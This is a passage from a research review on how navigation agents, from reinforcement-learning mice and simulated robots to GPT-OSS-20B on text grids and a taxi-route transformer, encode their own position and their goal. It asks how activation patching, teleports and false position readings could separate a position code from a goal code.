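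A second kind of edit changed how strongly the mouse pursued a goal. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it had no effect. These vectors seem to weaken or strengthen the pull of a goal rather than encode a position that can be shifted.

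Mini and colleagues, like Banino and colleagues, mainly edited the goal code. To perturb the self-position code, a researcher would look for channels that track the mouse. Copying the activity of these channels from a run with the mouse at another junction, in the same maze with the same cheese, should make the network choose the correct move for that junction. The sizes and directions of endpoint shifts in an open arena do not apply to the maze, because walls stand between the mouse and most squares.

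Recent work on goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input, has run the same kind of test on larger samples. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the agent's position and trained network fixed and changed only the target, for 20,000 pairs of start and goal in each of three policies. It compared the direction of the resulting action with the direction of the action for the final goal, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A target halfway along the shortest path scored 0.789, and a target at the same distance from the start but off the path scored −0.072. The policies respond to where the target is, but the experiment cannot show how they represent their own location.

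*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) changes the representation of the goal in some runs and of the agent's state in others to find out which one limits learning. But it changes what the learner receives, not the codes inside a trained agent.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) edits the codes for places. When the researchers gave a patch of the floor the same internal code as the goal, the agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often made a detour into it, even on trips that ended at the true goal. When they gave every place in one of four rooms the negative of the goal's code, the agent found routes around that room. The paper's explanation is that the agent treats resemblance to the goal as a kind of reward, which fits the detours better than a comparator does. A comparator's position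 code would be false only inside the patch, so it might stop there if it happened to walk in, but from outside it would keep heading for the true goal.

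## Agents that are teleported or given false position readings

Banino and colleagues gave their agent a false goal but never a false position. Other groups have disturbed position in trained agents by moving the agent without warning, corrupting its location reading, changing how far each command moves it, or overwriting the activity that tracks its position. Most were testing how robust or map-like an agent is, so they recorded how often it reached its goal. A comparator account makes a more specific prediction about where a misled agent will stop.

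### Success rates and signed errors

In point-goal navigation, a standard task for simulated robots, the robot starts in a building it has never seen and receives the coordinates of a goal relative to its starting point. A trip usually counts as a success if the robot signals its arrival within 20 centimetres of the goal.

If an experimenter makes a perfect comparator robot's position code read a metre too far north, the robot stops a metre south of the goal on every trip and scores zero. A robot whose steering breaks down under the same change stops all over the building and also scores about zero. If the shift is only 15 centimetres, the comparator misses by exactly 15 centimetres every time and scores 100 per cent, the same as a robot that ignores its position code. The signed error, which is the arrow from the goal to the stopping place, distinguishes all these cases.

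An agent's success rate can also fall when its position and goal codes are both correct. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated robots that received their exact location throughout. Dirt on the camera lens cut their success rate from 98.8 per cent to 33.6 per cent, and disabling turns in one direction cut it to 20.6 per cent.

Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, noticed part of this problem. Their robots without location readings succeeded on only 9.9 per cent of trips, yet on average stopped 1.57 metres from the goal. The researchers therefore introduced a score that multiplies the fraction of the distance covered by the efficiency of the path. A robot that starts ten metres away and takes the shortest route but stops a metre short scores 0.9 instead of zero.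 By this measure, the robots without location readings scored 0.73 and robots with perfect readings scored 0.87. The score ignores the direction of the error, so a robot that always stops a metre north of its goal scores the same as one that stops a metre away on a different side each time.

### False and missing location readings

Perfect location readings are unrealistic indoors, so Datta and colleagues added a network that estimates each movement by comparing successive depth images. When its movements were exact, the robot succeeded in 94.8 per cent of trials with perfect readings, 9.9 per cent with none and 53.5 per cent with estimated movements, so the estimates restored about half of the lost success. A fixed table of how far each action should move the robot gave 31.1 per cent, because it is wrong whenever the robot hits something.

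The researchers then added movement errors measured on a real robot, and the movement estimates hardly helped. After retraining, the success rate was 6.0 per cent with the estimates, 2.8 per cent without location readings and 92.4 per cent with perfect ones.

Robots that had learned with exact movements ended 3.35 metres from the goal on average once their movements became noisy. When the researchers retrained only the position estimator on noisy movements and left the steering policy unchanged, the average fell to 2.00 metres. Under the same noise, robots with no position estimate ended 2.26 metres away, so a badly wrong estimate was worse than none. These results suggest that the policy used its position estimate, although the robots with and without an estimate had also trained differently.

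Datta and colleagues also plot a trip on which the estimated path drifts well away from the true one and the robot signals arrival at the edge of the success zone. A comparator would make this kind of error, but one trip does not show whether the robot's misses match the estimator's errors in direction and size.

Even with a full set of signed errors, we would learn little about how the policy works, because a hand-written formula subtracts each estimated movement from the vector to the goal and the policy receives only the result. The robot therefore stores a single vector, as a homing ant does in the simplest account of its navigation.

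In one of the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, every 25-centimetre forward step veered ten degrees to one side. A robot that did not detect the drift would miss its goal by about 17 centimetres for every metre travelled, so it would fail on any trip longer than about 1.15 metres. Success fell only from 98.8 to 95.7 per cent, and path efficiency from 83 to 76 per cent. The location sensor kept reporting the robot's true position, so the robot could detect the drift, and both a comparator and a learned map should correct for it.

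*Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (Zhao and Wong, 2024) reports tests of an agent whose position reading was corrupted with random noise. The agent has no camera. It receives a rough overhead map with the start and goal marked, plus its own position, orientation and speed. It trained on 20 mazes and was tested on new ones without exploring them first. Its paths stayed fairly efficient even when the noise was half the width of a map cell. A hand-written planner got stuck or ran out of time under the same noise, although it had the exact map and scale.

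The agent's other inputs do not reveal where it is in the maze, so it must be using the position reading to some extent. But random noise has no consistent direction, so it should not consistently shift where a comparator stops. The goal is also a whole cell, so an agent aiming for the middle can be nearly half a cell off and still succeed. A better test would be to add the same offset to every reading, such as one cell north. A comparator should then stop one cell south of the goal, if no wall is in the way.

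### Recovering from a teleport

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find a goal in a maze using camera images and their own velocity. Each time an agent reached the goal, the researchers moved it to a random place and it had to find the goal again. In some mazes the goal also moved between episodes, so the agent had to remember where it had found the goal.

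A linear probe was trained to read the agent's location from its recurrent memory, choosing among 50 places in the small maze. Just after a teleport, the probe's predictions were spread over many places. As the agent moved and saw more of the maze, they narrowed to nearly the right one. The best agent in the small maze with a moving goal took 14.0 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time and 7.1 seconds on later trips.

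In the large maze with a moving goal, the same type of agent took 15.4 seconds to reach the goal the first time and 15.0 seconds to return to it. Another type took 15.9 and then 16.0 seconds, although the probe identified its location correctly 81.5 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore hold its position fairly accurately in memory and still return no faster. In a third maze, an agent with a probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent returned in 3.2 seconds, while one with 68.5 per cent returned in 2.7. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the symmetry of this maze let the faster agent manage without knowing exactly where it was.

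The experiment changed the agent's location without directly altering its internal code. As with Banino and colleagues' agent, the first steps after a teleport would be the most informative, but the researchers report how long each trip took, not the agent's initial direction.

### Agents that cannot see

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that had no vision. At each step, the agents received the goal's coordinates and their own exact position and heading, all relative to the start. They had to find walls by bumping into them. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal on 95 per cent of trips of up to 30 metres, along paths 63 per cent as efficient as the shortest one.

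These agents receive their position and goal as separate numbers, so a researcher could test the comparator by falsifying one at a time. But the designers also gave the agents their distance from the goal, capped at half a metre, because without it they did not learn to stop reliably. This distance is part of a comparator's output. If a researcher falsified the position reading and left the distance correct, the agent might head for the wrong place and then fail to stop there.

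Wijmans and colleagues copied the agent's memory instead of falsifying its position readings. After an agent walked from a start to a goal, they placed a second agent at the same start and loaded the first agent's final memory into it. The second agent's path efficiency was 85 per cent. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor the first agent had never touched. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

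The memory accounts for only part of the increase from 63 to 85 per cent. Second agents that began with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network, were about 13 percentage points less efficient than those with the real memory. The remaining nine points or so must have come from other differences, such as leaving out the trips on which the first agent had failed.

In a harder version, the researchers set the location and heading readings to zero, so the second agent had only the transferred memory and its last action to go on. It often completed trips of up to five metres but did worse on longer ones. Return trips were easier because it started facing directly away from its destination and could make progress by turning round and walking. To complete the other trips, it had to path-integrate from its own actions.

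This experiment shows that a recurrent network can build a usable position code without a sensor, at least over a few metres and when its movements are exact, but not that the original agent steers by such a code. The second agent learned to read transferred memories during its own training, so it resembles an elaborate probe. Activation patching instead edits the network under study, which has had no training in using the edits. In the harder version, the second agent had also trained with the position readings set to zero. Zeroing them in an agent that relied on them would be more revealing, because a comparator should then walk past its goal, as it would if its position code were erased.

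Wijmans and colleagues also trained the same type of agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest paths there and always reached the goal, but it never succeeded in a new house. It appears to have learned a map from place to action instead of a general rule. Agents with the same architecture can therefore navigate by different mechanisms, depending on their training, so a researcher can't infer a comparator from the architecture alone.

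### Changed gain and unexpected pushes

In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024), Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki used a task they had previously given to macaques. A target appears on the ground one to four metres away for 0.3 seconds, then vanishes. The subject steers to the remembered spot with a joystick and gets a reward for stopping within 65 centimetres of it. The subject has no lasting landmarks, so it has to work out its movement from its commands and the way the ground streams past.

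The researchers compared networks that differed in how strictly they separated tasks. In the most modular agent, a recurrent network estimates the state of the world and passes the estimate to a second, memoryless network that helps choose the action. After training, they changed how far each joystick command moved the agent and, in another test, pushed it at random. The most modular agent still made accurate estimates and steered well from the start, much as macaques do. Agents with less specialised parts did worse.

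The gain test makes a signed prediction. Suppose the agent estimates its speed by giving weight *w* to its own commands and 1 − *w* to the streaming ground, and the experimenter secretly doubles the gain. For a target at distance *D*, the agent's estimate reaches *D* when it has really travelled

2*D*/(2 − *w*)

An agent that relies only on its movement commands (*w* = 1) travels twice as far as it should, while one that relies only on vision stops at the right place. With equal weights, the agent travels four metres to a target three metres away. With a weight of 0.3 on its commands, it overshoots by about half a metre but still earns the reward. The reward rate would therefore not reveal a sizeable error in the position code.

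Zhang and colleagues measure signed errors in the ordinary task, comparing the distance and angle of each stop with those of the target. All the agents stopped slightly short, as the monkeys did. The researchers explain this as a way to save time, since stopping at the near edge of the reward zone earns the same reward as stopping at the centre. As with the ants that stopped early on open ground, a researcher would have to subtract this usual undershoot before attributing an error to a false position code.

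A drone can face a similar disturbance when something else temporarily takes over its controls. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains drones for such interruptions. With three other aircraft present, drones without memory succeeded on about 10 per cent of flights, while drones with recurrent memory passed 75 per cent at every stage up to ten aircraft. A probe could read the drone's current position from its memory and, less accurately, its position 30 steps earlier, but a probe cannot show whether the drone uses that information to steer.

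### Overwriting the position code

Of the studies in this group, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) intervenes most directly on a position code. Hawes and Nolan trained a 512-unit recurrent network on a version of a task that mice perform. The agent moves along a track 200 units long and has to stop in an unmarked reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step it senses how fast it has moved and chooses to go or stop. On half of the training trips, a cue also indicated when it was in the zone.

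The agent still stopped in the zone without the cue when the researchers halved or doubled its speed. If it had been timing its run, it would have stopped about halfway there at half speed. The speed signal stayed correct, so a comparator that used path integration should also have reached the zone.

Two combinations of units accounted for most of the variation in the network's activity. Together they traced a loop, with each point corresponding to a place on the track. Hawes and Nolan then clamped these combinations at the values for a chosen place while the agent moved. When that place was far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped on the track. When it was in the zone or just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. The clamp also largely overrode the cue, so the agent stopped in response to the cue only when the clamped place was close to the zone.

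A comparator would do the same. If the position code is stuck far from the goal, the difference between position and goal never reaches zero, and if it is stuck at the goal, the difference is always zero. The results are therefore consistent with a comparator, but a frozen code gives no endpoint to measure. The researchers could get one by setting the code 20 units ahead of the true position at every step, since they already have its values for 100 places. If the agent uses a comparator, it should then stop between 75 and 85.

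Some of their other results do involve endpoints. They silenced each unit in turn and ranked the units by how far this moved the preferred stopping place. Turning the output of a few top-ranked units up or down then shifted the stopping place predictably. They had chosen these units for their effect on stopping, so it is not surprising that the stopping place moved. The units might also carry the network's learned record of where the reward is, rather than its own position.

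They also kept only the strongest patterns in the network's connections, which impaired its path integration. At half speed, these reduced networks tended to run past the zone or not stop at all, and at double speed they stopped too early. Both errors would occur if the position code lagged behind the agent at low speeds and ran ahead at high ones. Ants similarly overshoot on stilts and stop short on stumps.

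Holding the sixth-largest combination of units at a fixed value cut rewards on uncued trips by 93 per cent, but a probe could still decode the agent's location almost as well as before. A researcher who looked only at rewards might have mistaken this combination for the position code.

### The goal side of the same agents

The table lists what each study changed, what it reported about errors, and whether it also gave the same agent a false goal.

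| Study | What changed | Errors reported | False goal in the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirowski and colleagues | The agent's location | Time to return | No |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Location input, set to zero; memory, copied to a second agent | Success and path efficiency | No |
| Datta and colleagues | Movement estimates fed to the policy | Average distance from the goal, without direction | No |
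| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Movement, with a correct location input | Success, path efficiency, collisions and distance | No |
| Zhao and Wong | Location input, with random noise | Path efficiency | Only intermediate goals planned on a corrupted map, not a shift of known size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distance moved per command; pushes | Accurate steering in the modular agent | No |
| Hawes and Nolan | Internal activity | Stopping in the predicted direction | No |

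Hawes and Nolan's track network had no goal input to falsify, because the reward zone never moved and its location was built into the weights. A learned map from place to action explains the clamp results as well as a comparison of position with goal does. Hawes and Nolan also trained a network in a two-dimensional maze, where one of five cues told the agent which reward zone to visit. Swapping the cue halfway through one trip and shifting the position code on another would test both the goal and position codes in the same agent. With only five goals, though, the network could have memorised a separate map from place to action for each.

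The firefly agents suit the full test better. Their targets can be anywhere in a wide sector, and there are no walls or landmarks to correct a shifted code. But such an agent may store only the remaining vector to the target, which would leave no separate self-position and goal codes to shift.

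## Moving the agent or the goal inside a language model

In most of the artificial agents discussed so far, researchers perturbed either the position or the goal. Raghu Arghal and colleagues tried both on one language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. It moved through text grids with one symbol per cell: A for the agent, G for the goal, # for a wall and an underscore for open floor. At every step it received the whole current grid, wrote out some reasoning, and chose to go up, down, left or right.

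The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose a move on a shortest route 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time in the largest.

### Reading a map out of the activations

Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe. They gave it the model's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, together with the coordinates of one cell. The probe labelled that cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor, and repeating this for every cell produced a map. About 70 per cent of the labels were right. On 11 by 11 grids, accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

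The probe correctly identified the agent's cell 72 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, and the goal's cell 83 to 99 per cent. But it also gave the "agent" and "goal" labels to neighbouring cells. When the researchers took only the most likely cell for each, that cell was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids.

Some of this blur may come from the probe's training. A 15 by 15 grid has one agent among its 225 cells, but the researchers repeated the rare labels in the training data until all labels were equally common. This rewards the probe for labelling uncertain cells "agent".

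The researchers next checked whether moves that were wrong on the true grid were best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent were, ranging from 88.4 per cent in nearly open grids to 37.4 per cent in mazes. A maze without loops has one best move at each cell, so a random wrong move would match the decoded map at most about one time in three. The maze result is only slightly above that. In open grids, two moves are often equally good, which makes chance matches more common. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid better (87 per cent) than the decoded map (82.5 per cent), so the model was using information that the probe did not recover.

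### Copying activations between grids

Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 grids in which only the agent or only the goal had moved. They kept a pair only if no move was best in both grids and the model chose a best move in each. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, in both directions. Each copy covered all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, or the tokens just after it.

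Copying one layer at a time (layer 7, 15 or 23) changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs, while copying all layers at once always changed it. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs. A patch with no effect would also pass this control, so the control is informative only for patches strong enough to change a move.

The all-layer patch is too broad to reveal much about how the model represents position. Later tokens get information about the grid only from the grid's own tokens, so overwriting those at every layer has the same effect as swapping the prompt, if the model generates its reasoning after the patch. Copying only the changed cells also has this effect, because the rest of the two prompts is identical. An all-layer patch on the token just before the action is bound to work too, because it overwrites the final activations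 that determine the answer.

In the main text, the researchers write that all-layer patches worked only on the grid's tokens or on the token just before the action, where such patches had to work. In the appendix, they describe all-layer patching as always effective. If the main text is right, overwriting every layer of the tokens before the reasoning had no effect. That would be the study's most informative result, because it would mean the model doesn't take its position from the tokens where the probe found that position.

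The published counts pool the pairs in which the agent moved with those in which the goal moved. The total is zero in every condition, so the count is zero for both kinds of pair. The two perturbations therefore had the same effect, and the study shows no dissociation between a position code and a goal code.

If a narrower patch worked, open grids would allow a sharper test. Suppose the agent is in column 2 and the goal is in column 4 of the same row, so the best move is right. Shifting the agent's code three columns to the right, or the goal's code three columns to the left, should make a comparator go left. Shifting both codes one column to the right should not change its move.

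### Why patching one layer might fail

The model may represent its position in many places at once. A patch on the grid at layer 7 doesn't remove the information about the true grid that earlier layers have already passed to later tokens. Some patches also came too late. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last or second to last, depending on whether the count starts at 0 or 1. A patch there has almost no layers left to affect an answer several tokens later, so perhaps a third of the runs had little chance of success.

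The reasoning text also contains information about the original grid, so a patch on the tokens after it has to compete with what the model has already written. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, measured the strength of this competition using the same model in a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched its actual prompt 0.13 to 0.17. In half of all decisions, the preferred move stopped changing before the midpoint of the reasoning.

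Editing activations near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of equal length. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. These edits targeted the choice of move, so they don't test a position code directly. Okcu and colleagues also found that the position became harder to read after reasoning. On states not used to train the probe, its top prediction was within one step of the true cell 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards.

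A third possibility is that the model represents its position but makes little use of it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, report a similar gap for the value of each move. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models in 5 by 5 grids where the agent saw only the four neighbouring cells and remembered the rest. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 37.5 per cent of states. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in 0.1 per cent.

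But a model may use information even when one way of editing it has little effect. When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the models' preferences hardly changed. They then learned a second direction from how activations change when a cell switches from free to blocked. Edits along this direction shifted preferences more consistently, mostly in the later layers. With these edits, GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on 64 of 100 maps instead of 58, and the smaller Qwen model on 30 instead of 14.

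### A grid in full view

The fully visible grid limits what any of these edits could show. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't need path integration, because the letter A marks its location at every step. Errors in its position code can't build up over a trip, and an edit that shifts the code lasts for one move at most, because the next prompt shows the true position. Experimenters can therefore measure an edit's effect on the next move but not on the endpoint, unless they repeat the edit at every step.

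Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which the agent could see only cells that were within three steps and not hidden by a wall. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it did not walk into walls. The team therefore used only fully visible grids for the main study. The partially visible grids hid walls and sometimes the goal but still marked the agent's own cell, so they would not have tested path integration.

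### Position edits that work in other models

Researchers have moved objects inside other language models, though in tasks with no navigation goal. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They then added a vector for a different direction just before the model answered where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3 per cent of 600 cases. The edit always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 times in 100 for "behind".

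An edit at that point may only make the model more likely to produce the word "left", without changing where anything is in its representation of the scene. One can check by asking a question whose answer follows from the new position but doesn't name it. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports such a test in models that take images as well as text. When one object was on the left, shifting the other object's code to the right made the answer "far" more likely and "near" less likely, which a bias towards the word "right" would not do. Across the models tested, editing an object's code changed which of two places the model gave for it in a median of 64.6 per cent of cases.

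*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies the same idea more strictly to language models trained to write down the running state of a system with known rules. The researchers changed the activations for one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, and when the researchers changed the operation, the answer changed accordingly. An activation edit can therefore override the written text, at least in models trained to keep such a record.

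The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) patched activations from a different path into language models as they followed a list of spatial instructions. The answers shifted towards the other path, most strongly with patches at layers 14 to 18, while patches at the final layers had little effect. Arghal and colleagues tested only one layer in the middle of their model.

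### A transformer that has to track its position

The strongest position edit comes from a model that is given no map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer that other researchers had trained from scratch on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Its input is an origin, a destination and the turns taken so far, so it must compute its location from its moves. It has a language model's architecture but was never trained on ordinary text.

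Beckmann and colleagues computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations the model produced there and subtracting the overall average. They took two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted X's vector at a single layer and added T's. The model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination in 93.0 per cent of 200 cases. It did so in none of the cases without the edit, and in 8.0 per cent with the vectors of random intersections. When they used a probe's directions instead, the success rate never exceeded 59.0 per cent. Failed edits along probe directions, such as those in the grid studies, are therefore weak evidence that a model does not use its position.

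The same model contains what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which represents the bearing from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was within about 18 degrees of that bearing in half the cases. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of distant destinations the taxi reached fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing an equally large random part of the activations left that share at 94 per cent. Damaging the position code, by contrast, caused illegal moves.

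This is close to a double dissociation, but not between position and goal. The compass already combines the two, so setting it overrides the result of comparing them instead of changing one of the inputs. The position edits are also inconclusive, because X and T were both next to the destination and the researchers checked only one move. A model that had memorised the right move for each pair of place and destination would pass the same test.

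Shifting the position code and then reading the compass would test whether the model compares its position with its destination. If the destination is ten blocks north and the position code moves ten blocks east, the compass should turn from north to north-west. The experimenter would then replace the destination code with one for a place ten blocks further east and check that the compass turns the other way, to north-east.

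A single position edit might fade quickly, because the model computes its location partly from the positions it stored at earlier moves. Erasing all the stored positions cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent, while keeping only the last six restored it to 91.7 per cent. To hold the taxi's position code at a false place for a whole trip, an experimenter would probably have to shift the stored positions too.
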